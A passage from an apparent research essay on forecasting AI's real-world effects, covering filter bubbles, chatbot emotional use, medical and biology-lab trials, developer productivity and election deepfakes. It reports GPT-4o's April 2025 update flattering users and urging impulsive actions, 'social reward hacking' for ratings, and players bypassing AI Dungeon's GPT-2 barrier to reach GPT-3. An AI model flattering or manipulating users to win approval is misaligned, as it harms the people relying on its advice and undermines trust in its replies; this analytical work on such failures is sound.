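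The behaviour forecast has been inaccurate in several cases. Gauthier and colleagues cite four studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations that found little evidence of filter bubbles. They found a similar pattern among Democrats in their own data from X. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds but only 5.4% in their chronological feeds, so the algorithm showed them more of the other side than the accounts they chose to follow did. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose slightly, from 52.4% in the chronological feed to 54.2% in the ranked one. In both groups, the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side, which is closer to what the filter-bubble theory predicts.

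People see a lot of political material that they agree with. Researchers working with Meta found considerable ideological segregation in the news that reached Facebook users. Some of this segregation comes from users' own choices about which friends, pages and groups to follow. Politics is a smaller part of many feeds than the debate suggests. Zaman and colleagues estimate that 18% of the posts from the pages and groups that American users followed were political, and most of the rest concerned entertainment and everyday life.

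The outcome forecast has not been much more accurate. In the 2020 collaboration, reducing the number of posts from like-minded sources did not measurably change polarisation. Other researchers tried to reduce it by showing people more from the opposing party, and Piccardi and colleagues report that polarisation fell in one large field experiment and rose in another. On the present evidence, a law requiring chronological feeds to reduce polarisation would probably reduce engagement but leave hostility between the parties about the same.

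These null results are limited because most of the experiments lasted weeks or months, while the theory concerns years. A small average effect could also hide a large one among a few heavy users. Experiments that change only some people's feeds can't detect effects on parties and newspapers, because those effects reach everyone, including the people whose feeds weren't changed. Facebook's staff were worried about effects of this kind in 2019.

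The X experiment is consistent with a weaker version of the filter-bubble fear. People who switched on the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive to such messages. Under the filter-bubble theory, their dislike of the other party should also have grown, but it stayed the same. The change was in their views on Ukraine, which the theory does not cover.

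## Which uses of chatbots did their developers fail to foresee?

Recommender systems have a fixed job, and their designers were surprised mainly by how people responded to it. Chatbot users also decide what the job is, and developers can be wrong about a use in three ways. They may not imagine it at all, so it is missing from their picture of the input distribution *D*. They may imagine it but wrongly expect it to be rare, and so give it too little weight in that picture. Or they may know about it but misjudge its effects, which can happen even if they have *D* exactly right.

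Almost any use looks obvious once people have taken it up, so the fair way to judge whether developers foresaw it is to check what they wrote beforehand. A single document can prove that someone had thought of a use, but failing to find one doesn't prove that nobody had.

The developers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, knew by August 2020 that people could use the game to get at the model itself. Ganguli and colleagues describe players' ability to make the game discuss anything as "general backdoor access to GPT-3", and the game's creator, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), had already written about "backdoor access" that month. He told people who were using the game to test GPT-3 that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, an older and weaker model. The company had arranged this to keep players from using the game as a way into OpenAI's programming interface, but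 the barrier covered only the first reply. It is unclear from the post whether the developers thought of this use before the launch or only after watching players do it.

### What did OpenAI know about emotional use?

Emotional support and personal advice are a much bigger case. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was fully recognising that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. By this account, OpenAI had imagined the use but thought it fairly rare.

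OpenAI's own research makes the account look incomplete. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint project that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab began in the last quarter of 2024. The researchers built classifiers that use a language model to look for signs such as loneliness, requests for support or pet names. They ran these on more than 3 million conversations, and no person read the conversations. In November 2024 they also surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode, asking among other things whether they considered ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority said they did.

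Emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated among a small share of users. Among about 6,000 of the heaviest voice users, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Someone who looked only at ChatGPT's overall traffic could therefore have correctly concluded that emotional use was rare and still missed the people for whom it was routine.

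Phang and colleagues also warned about "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot exploits social cues such as mirroring and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) to raise users' ratings of it. The paper appeared about three weeks before OpenAI released an update with much the same fault.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. According to the company, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

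OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The post of 2 May explained that in the last stage of training, several reward signals rate the model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and training makes the highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

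An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply leads by

[0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*] − [0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*] = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

The honest reply's lead disappears at *w* = 1/3. Suppose *w* starts at 0.1 and three separate changes each add 0.1. Any one alone gives *w* = 0.2, and training still favours the honest reply by 0.08. All three together give *w* = 0.4, and training favours the flattering reply by 0.04, which a team testing the changes one at a time would have missed.

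OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, with some tests of high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

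The company then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and it later described this as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured approval, which the new training signal also rewarded. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

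OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said that behaviour and personality problems could block future launches even when A/B results were good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy.

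The episode best fits the third kind of failure, a known use whose effects the developer misjudged. The Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance. But the release process had no test that measured sycophancy and did not yet include this research. OpenAI had identified *c* but had not estimated its rate.

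We don't know how the update affected people. It was fully live for only a few days, but 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's posts describe the model's replies in some detail and contain no estimate of how many users acted on them.

### The removal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the models users could choose. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a source of support. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over the objections of people who were attached to it.

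OpenAI reported less sycophancy, less unhealthy emotional reliance, and over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies with GPT-5, the new default, than with GPT-4o. A comparison of the two models' replies would therefore have supported the switch. But the protesters were reacting to the loss of a model they knew, and no test of GPT-5's replies could have measured that.

Here too, OpenAI had some warning, nine months before the protest. In the November 2024 survey, both the heavy voice users and a random sample of voice users appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress. The survey was a weak basis for predicting a protest, since people chose whether to answer it, and OpenAI offered it only on the website although the newest voice mode had started on phones.

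### How common is emotional use?

The answer depends on what researchers count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch to July 2025. OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming used an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations and found that self-expression was a relatively small share of use. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for another 0.4%, according to a summary by the United Nations University.

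Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used a different definition. It counted conversations that people held for emotional or psychological reasons, including interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic role-play. It excluded those in which people were producing content, such as stories or blog posts. Of about 4.5 million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, 131,484, or 2.9%, met the definition. Claude is for adults only, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, so the figure is weak evidence about products built for companionship.

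In another Anthropic analysis, of one million conversations, users asked for personal advice in about 6%, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, and relationships only 12%. The 6% figure is higher than 2.9% at least partly because someone can ask whether to accept a job without seeking emotional support. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show whether such use has grown.

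OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) concerns much rarer and more serious cases. The table sets its estimates beside the broader ones.

| Product | What the researchers counted | Share of conversations | Share of messages | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Requests for personal advice | about 6% | – | – |
| Claude | Conversations with an emotional or psychological motive | 2.9% | – | – |
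| Claude | Companionship and role-play | under 0.5% | – | – |
| ChatGPT | Relationships and personal reflection | – | 1.9% | – |
| ChatGPT | Possible signs of suicidal thoughts or plans | – | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | – | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | – | 0.01% | 0.07% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The last three categories overlap because one person may show more than one kind of sign.

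### Small shares of a very large number

By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection came to about 340 million. The Decoder applied the October estimates to 800 million weekly users and calculated that 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. If ChatGPT responded well to 99% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning, 12,000 a week would still get a bad response.

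The number of people affected can also grow while the share stays the same. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and twice as many by October, so a constant 0.15% would have meant an increase from about 600,000 people to 1.2 million. A forecaster who predicted the share correctly but missed this growth would have been wrong by a factor of two.

A weekly share is a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs of attachment every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If different people did each week, it would be 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%. The actual yearly share must be between these figures. Where it falls matters because a small group with a lasting attachment needs different help from a large group going through a bad week.

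OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everybody else would flag 560 people correctly and about 500 by mistake. The measured share would be 0.106% instead of the true 0.07%. Experts also disagree about whether ChatGPT's replies are acceptable. Clinicians who judged them agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases.

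These shares also don't measure harm from chatbots. In a population of 800 million, many people would have suicidal thoughts or a psychotic episode even if ChatGPT didn't exist, and some of them may have got help because they used it. Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides and allege that ChatGPT contributed to them. Judging such an allegation involves asking what the person would have done without the chatbot.

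In a survey by Phang and colleagues, users credited ChatGPT with helping them cope with difficult situations. Anthropic compared the first three and last three messages that people wrote in emotional conversations with Claude and found that the tone usually became slightly more positive. This is only mild evidence of a benefit. As Anthropic points out, people tend to begin by describing a problem and then discuss it more neutrally, so the tone might improve even if nobody felt better.

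OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, almost a year after the survey that asked about friendship with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that August. In deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 50% of cases and the October version in 97%. Such a large improvement in two months suggests the behaviour was quite easy to change once the company measured it.

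Some risks become visible only over a longer period. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry safety-related facts from one conversation to the next, so that the model can connect a harmless-looking request with an earlier sign of distress. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant with difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI published no new estimates of how common these cases are.

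### Does talking to a chatbot make people lonelier?

The partnership that studied ChatGPT's traffic also ran a randomised trial on this question. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

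On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that something else, such as a holiday, could explain both changes. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it makes someone lonelier than not using it.

The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers adjusted for participants' first score on each measure. But they didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so people whose month was going badly for some other reason might have used the chatbot more. Heavy use could be a cause of loneliness, a result of it, or both.

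Random assignment gives better evidence about the type of chatbot. After the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, participants with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But the voices also led people to chat for longer, an average of 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 with text. The adjusted comparison therefore matches unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The advantage of voice also shrank among people who chatted longer. Longer use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than longer use of text.

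Phang and colleagues expected real-time speech to lead to more emotional use than text. Records of ordinary use seemed to support this, since most of their classifiers responded 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the text conversations contained the most emotional content. A likely explanation is that, in ordinary use, people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice. Fang and colleagues also suggest that text might bring out personal matters because typing is more private than speaking aloud. Anyone who relied on the usage records alone would have overestimated the effect of adding a voice.

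The trial also provides little evidence about the people who worry developers most. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished it, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, hardly more than the instructions required, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Nearly three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika or Character.ai. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, socialising fell while dependence and problematic use rose, but this group had only about 98 people.

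*Living with AI Companions*, a preprint from September 2026, links sustained companionship with an AI to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being.

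## How well do test results and expert forecasts predict measured outcomes?

A controlled study fairly tests an outcome forecast if someone recorded the forecast beforehand. Few studies of AI systems meet that condition. Two that do, one in laboratory biology and one in programming, produced results that surprised most of the forecasters. In a similar case in medicine, the prediction was implicit in the models' own test results.

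### Medical advice

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarises a 2026 trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. They had to identify the conditions that might be involved and choose the right next step. Participants who used one of three language models chose the right step no more often than a control group and were worse at identifying the conditions. The models performed strongly on their own, so anyone forecasting the trial from that performance would have expected a clear benefit.

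The trouble arose in the conversation, where information went missing between the user and the model and people had difficulty using the suggestions they got. Such losses multiply. As an invented example, suppose a model gives the right advice in 90% of cases when it has all the symptoms, but in only 50% when an important one is missing. If half of users leave one out, the advice is right in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of cases. If users then follow right advice 70% of the time, it leads to the right decision in 0.7 × 70% = 49% of cases. A test in which the researcher types in the complete scenario would measure only the model's 90% accuracy.

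Medical training may not be enough for people to benefit from a language model. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, those using a model did not reason significantly better, in the statistical sense, than those using conventional resources, although the model did well alone. With so few doctors, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A cheaper test would have a second language model play the patient. This would let a developer run thousands of whole consultations before release, whereas deployment simulation stops after one reply. But the developer would then have to forecast how people describe their symptoms as well as how the model behaves. A simulated patient given the full scenario may pass on every detail, which real people had trouble doing. To check whether the simulated patients are realistic, the developer would have to run the same scenarios with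 real people at least once.

The people in Bean's trial were not ill either. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully, so the trial is evidence about decisions on written cases, not about patients' health.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and test results gave them some reason for concern. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had by early 2025 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

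Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps people who have to do the work by hand. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. At the start these models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available in August.

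Participants received goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (small loops of DNA), and producing a virus that served as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.76).

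Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate forecasts). Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three tasks, and the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

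| | Internet only | With language models | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst. That ranking holds for the success rates, although the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. It is much less clear for the effect of the language models, which is what an outcome forecast is meant to predict. Judging by the medians, the two groups expected nearly the same gain in percentage points, and the virologists expected a smaller relative gain. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do, with or without AI.

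The trial also doesn't rule out any of the ratios in the table, because its 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are more informative about percentage points. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7, so the 15 points implied by the overall medians was too high.

Language models help novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On one set of virology questions, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. This suggests that novices can get useful knowledge from a chatbot but that much of its value is lost in the laboratory. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful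 resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. For the DNA task, which depended less on manual skill, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had language models came to think the models helped them less, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

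### Why the null result does not prove safety

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If the models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been about 75%.

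There were also signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (*p* = 0.059). When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models improved results on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers devised this analysis afterwards because completion rates were low, so the estimate is not reliable, but it does justify a larger trial.

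A real attacker might have more training than these participants, or work for longer than eight weeks. But the researchers made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the equipment and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. We therefore can't infer from a success rate of 5% that 5% of novices could make a virus, or from a difference of zero that chatbots could never help one.

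The result also depends on the models and users of summer 2025. Two-fifths of the participants who had language models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Users may become more skilled, and newer models or specialised biology tools may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and the figures provide no estimate for the models of 2026.

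After learning the results, the forecasters predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial. Their median forecast of the success rate for people with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That is close agreement, given that 4 successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 13%. The forecasters had also seen one another's earlier forecasts, so the agreement may reflect conformity as much as knowledge.

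METR proposes running a new trial every six months to check the faster benchmark tests that companies run in between. One of its researchers helped to run the first trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

### Developers who expected to be faster

The forecasts in the programming trial had the wrong sign. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, worked with 16 developers on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, and the equivalent of a coin toss decided for each one whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet,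 which were among the leading models at the time. The effect is

*S* = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The table applies the forecasts and the result to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 62 minutes |
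| The developers, forecast | 76 minutes |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes (95% interval 102 to 139) |

The developers were reasonable judges of their own work. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they were wrong about the difference between the two conditions, even after weeks of experience, so a survey at the end of the trial would have wrongly confirmed their forecast of that difference.

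Becker and colleagues found evidence for five explanations for the slowdown. For example, the AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The developers also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little. These conditions don't apply to a beginner or a new project. The researchers also expected that better systems might speed up even these developers.

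METR, which had run the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because more developers had refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

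Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would save 5 minutes on each of seven tasks and 50 minutes on each of the other three, so the true saving is (7 × 5 + 3 × 50)/1,000 = 18.5%. Half of all submitted tasks must be done without AI, so the developer withholds the three on which AI helps most. The trial then measures a saving of 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit.

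METR therefore thinks that its new estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis by an individual researcher, estimates a saving of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The developers' original forecast of 24% might be roughly right for the tools of late 2025, but it was about the tools of that spring. As a tool spreads, fewer people will agree to go without it, so its effects become harder to measure against a counterfactual.

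### From more code to more software

Saving developers a lot of time on individual tasks may have little effect on how much software reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, from 2022 to 2026. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task without supervision. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three, as a multiple of what the developer would otherwise have produced.

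| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The pattern was the same for the older tools. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

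Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review code and launch products. Their model combines the output of one stage with human effort at the next. In a simplified version with a single step and equal weights, final output is

*Y* = (½*X*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*H*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort, both set to 1 before AI arrives. The number ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If *X* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. If *X* rises without limit, output still rises by no more than 26%. Almost all the benefit has arrived by then, and further progress in writing code would add very little unless reviewing it became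 faster too.

Part of the decline between lines of code and releases may have another explanation. Becker and colleagues had pointed out that AI can increase the amount of code without increasing the work done, for example by producing longer code with the same function. If so, the early stages overstate the gain, which makes the decline look larger than it is.

Nobody randomly assigned the tools, and a developer might adopt one just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. As a check, they also applied their method to coding tools without AI. These precautions are sensible but can't exclude every difference between developers who adopt a tool and those who don't.

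The study then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Since the middle of 2025, the number of new apps had grown by varying amounts on three of them and hardly at all on the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefit could be larger.

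A different method produces a much smaller figure, even for coding activity. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised code output by 3.6%. The 3.6% seems to be an average over everyone, including people who hardly use AI, whereas the 180% is for developers who adopted every kind of tool. A forecaster estimating the effect on the whole industry has to choose between such figures before accounting for any bottleneck.

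### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Forecasts about elections are much harder to check because no experiment can compare an election with the same election without AI. In January 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, told Michigan Public (2024) that the "nightmare situation" was a bombshell image, video or recording released around election day. In a Pew survey cited by Schneier on Security (2024), nearly eight times as many Americans expected people to use AI mostly for bad purposes in the election as mostly for good ones.

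Some of what people feared did happen. A Democratic consultant commissioned calls to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Joe Biden's voice, and said he did it to raise the alarm about AI. But the large wave of deceptive deepfakes that people feared didn't come. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) found little clear evidence that AI had affected the US result, though some experts cautioned that the full story was not yet known.

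The sceptics' predictions held up better than the alarmists'. The Knight Institute's article was written by sceptics who had predicted beforehand that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". But neither side's forecast could be scored, because "most severe risk" has no probability attached and "apocalypse" has no agreed threshold. The later verdicts are also limited, because we would expect an absence of clear evidence about votes if nobody could measure the effect.

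The warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that 16 states passed laws on AI in elections, and that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls days after the New Hampshire calls. OpenAI refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of candidates in the month before the vote (PetaPixel, *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections*, 2024). Many of those requests were probably jokes, so the number doesn't measure how much deception the refusals prevented. PetaPixel's own explanation for the small effect of AI images is that they were not yet good enough, which would make 2024 a poor guide to later elections.

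A forecaster could avoid part of this problem by making the forecast conditional, for example, "If states pass no new laws, there is a 20% chance that a deepfake will change the vote in some state by at least one point." This separates the threat from the response to it. But states did pass new laws, so nobody could have scored that forecast either.

### Listing possible effects

Much of the work that goes by the name of foresight doesn't try to estimate probabilities. If a system has possible effects numbered *i*, each with a probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and a size *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, its expected effect is

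Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> × *s*<sub>*i*</sub>.

A list of effects gives the items in this sum, but not the two numbers needed for each one. The list is still useful because the sum would omit any effect that nobody thought of.

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked ordinary people in the United States to write a short story of at least 1,000 characters about the future effects of personal chatbots, and then to explain why those effects mattered to them. The researchers excluded 15 stories that were off topic and 14 whose writers withdrew after being asked whether a chatbot had written them, which left 106 participants. They sorted the effects into four groups, and one story could belong to several.

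| Effects described | Stories |
|---|---|
| Good for individuals | 47 (44.3%) |
| Bad for individuals | 40 (37.7%) |
| Good for society | 5 (4.7%) |
| Bad for society | 26 (24.5%) |

Some of the stories were good predictions. Participants wrote about chatbots as companions, life coaches and a comfort to people with depression, and about users who became dependent and isolated. Kieslich and colleagues published this a year before OpenAI acknowledged how people were using ChatGPT for personal advice. Asking a hundred people to write stories is cheap, and the results could have given a developer reason to start measuring emotional use earlier.

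The percentages show how often an effect came to the writers' minds, not how likely it is, so the 24.5% of stories that mentioned harm to society don't imply a 24.5% chance of harm. The instructions asked for creative and plausible stories, with a $2 bonus for the best, and a dramatic harm makes a better story than a small convenience. The answers also depend on who writes. White participants described bad effects in 59% of their stories and other participants in 44%, though the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because the sample was small.

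Language models can produce such lists too. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) trained two models on harms described in news articles from 266 outlets. Their Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote descriptions of about the same quality as GPT-4's, and the models trained on news covered some categories of harm that general-purpose ones missed. The researchers judged the results on coherence, detail, relevance and plausibility, none of which depends on whether the harm occurred. A model trained on the news will also tend to repeat worries that journalists already have.

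*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes how to estimate the likelihood of each malicious use on a list. Researchers first ask whether a system could serve the purpose, then how well it does so compared with other methods, and finally whether anyone uses it that way. The answers are fairly clear for the imitation of Biden's voice, which was possible, convincing enough to alarm officials, and actually used. The three stages don't measure how much it affected voters. The second stage comes closest to a forecast, since criminals have little reason to use an AI system that is no better than what they already have. But it also depends on the attackers' skills, resources and intentions, which researchers can seldom observe.

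### Does any method have a scored record?

Experts and superforecasters have a short track record. The largest part comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 people. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Scenario writing and lists of impacts have no such record, because they contain no probabilities to score.

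The forecasters did badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
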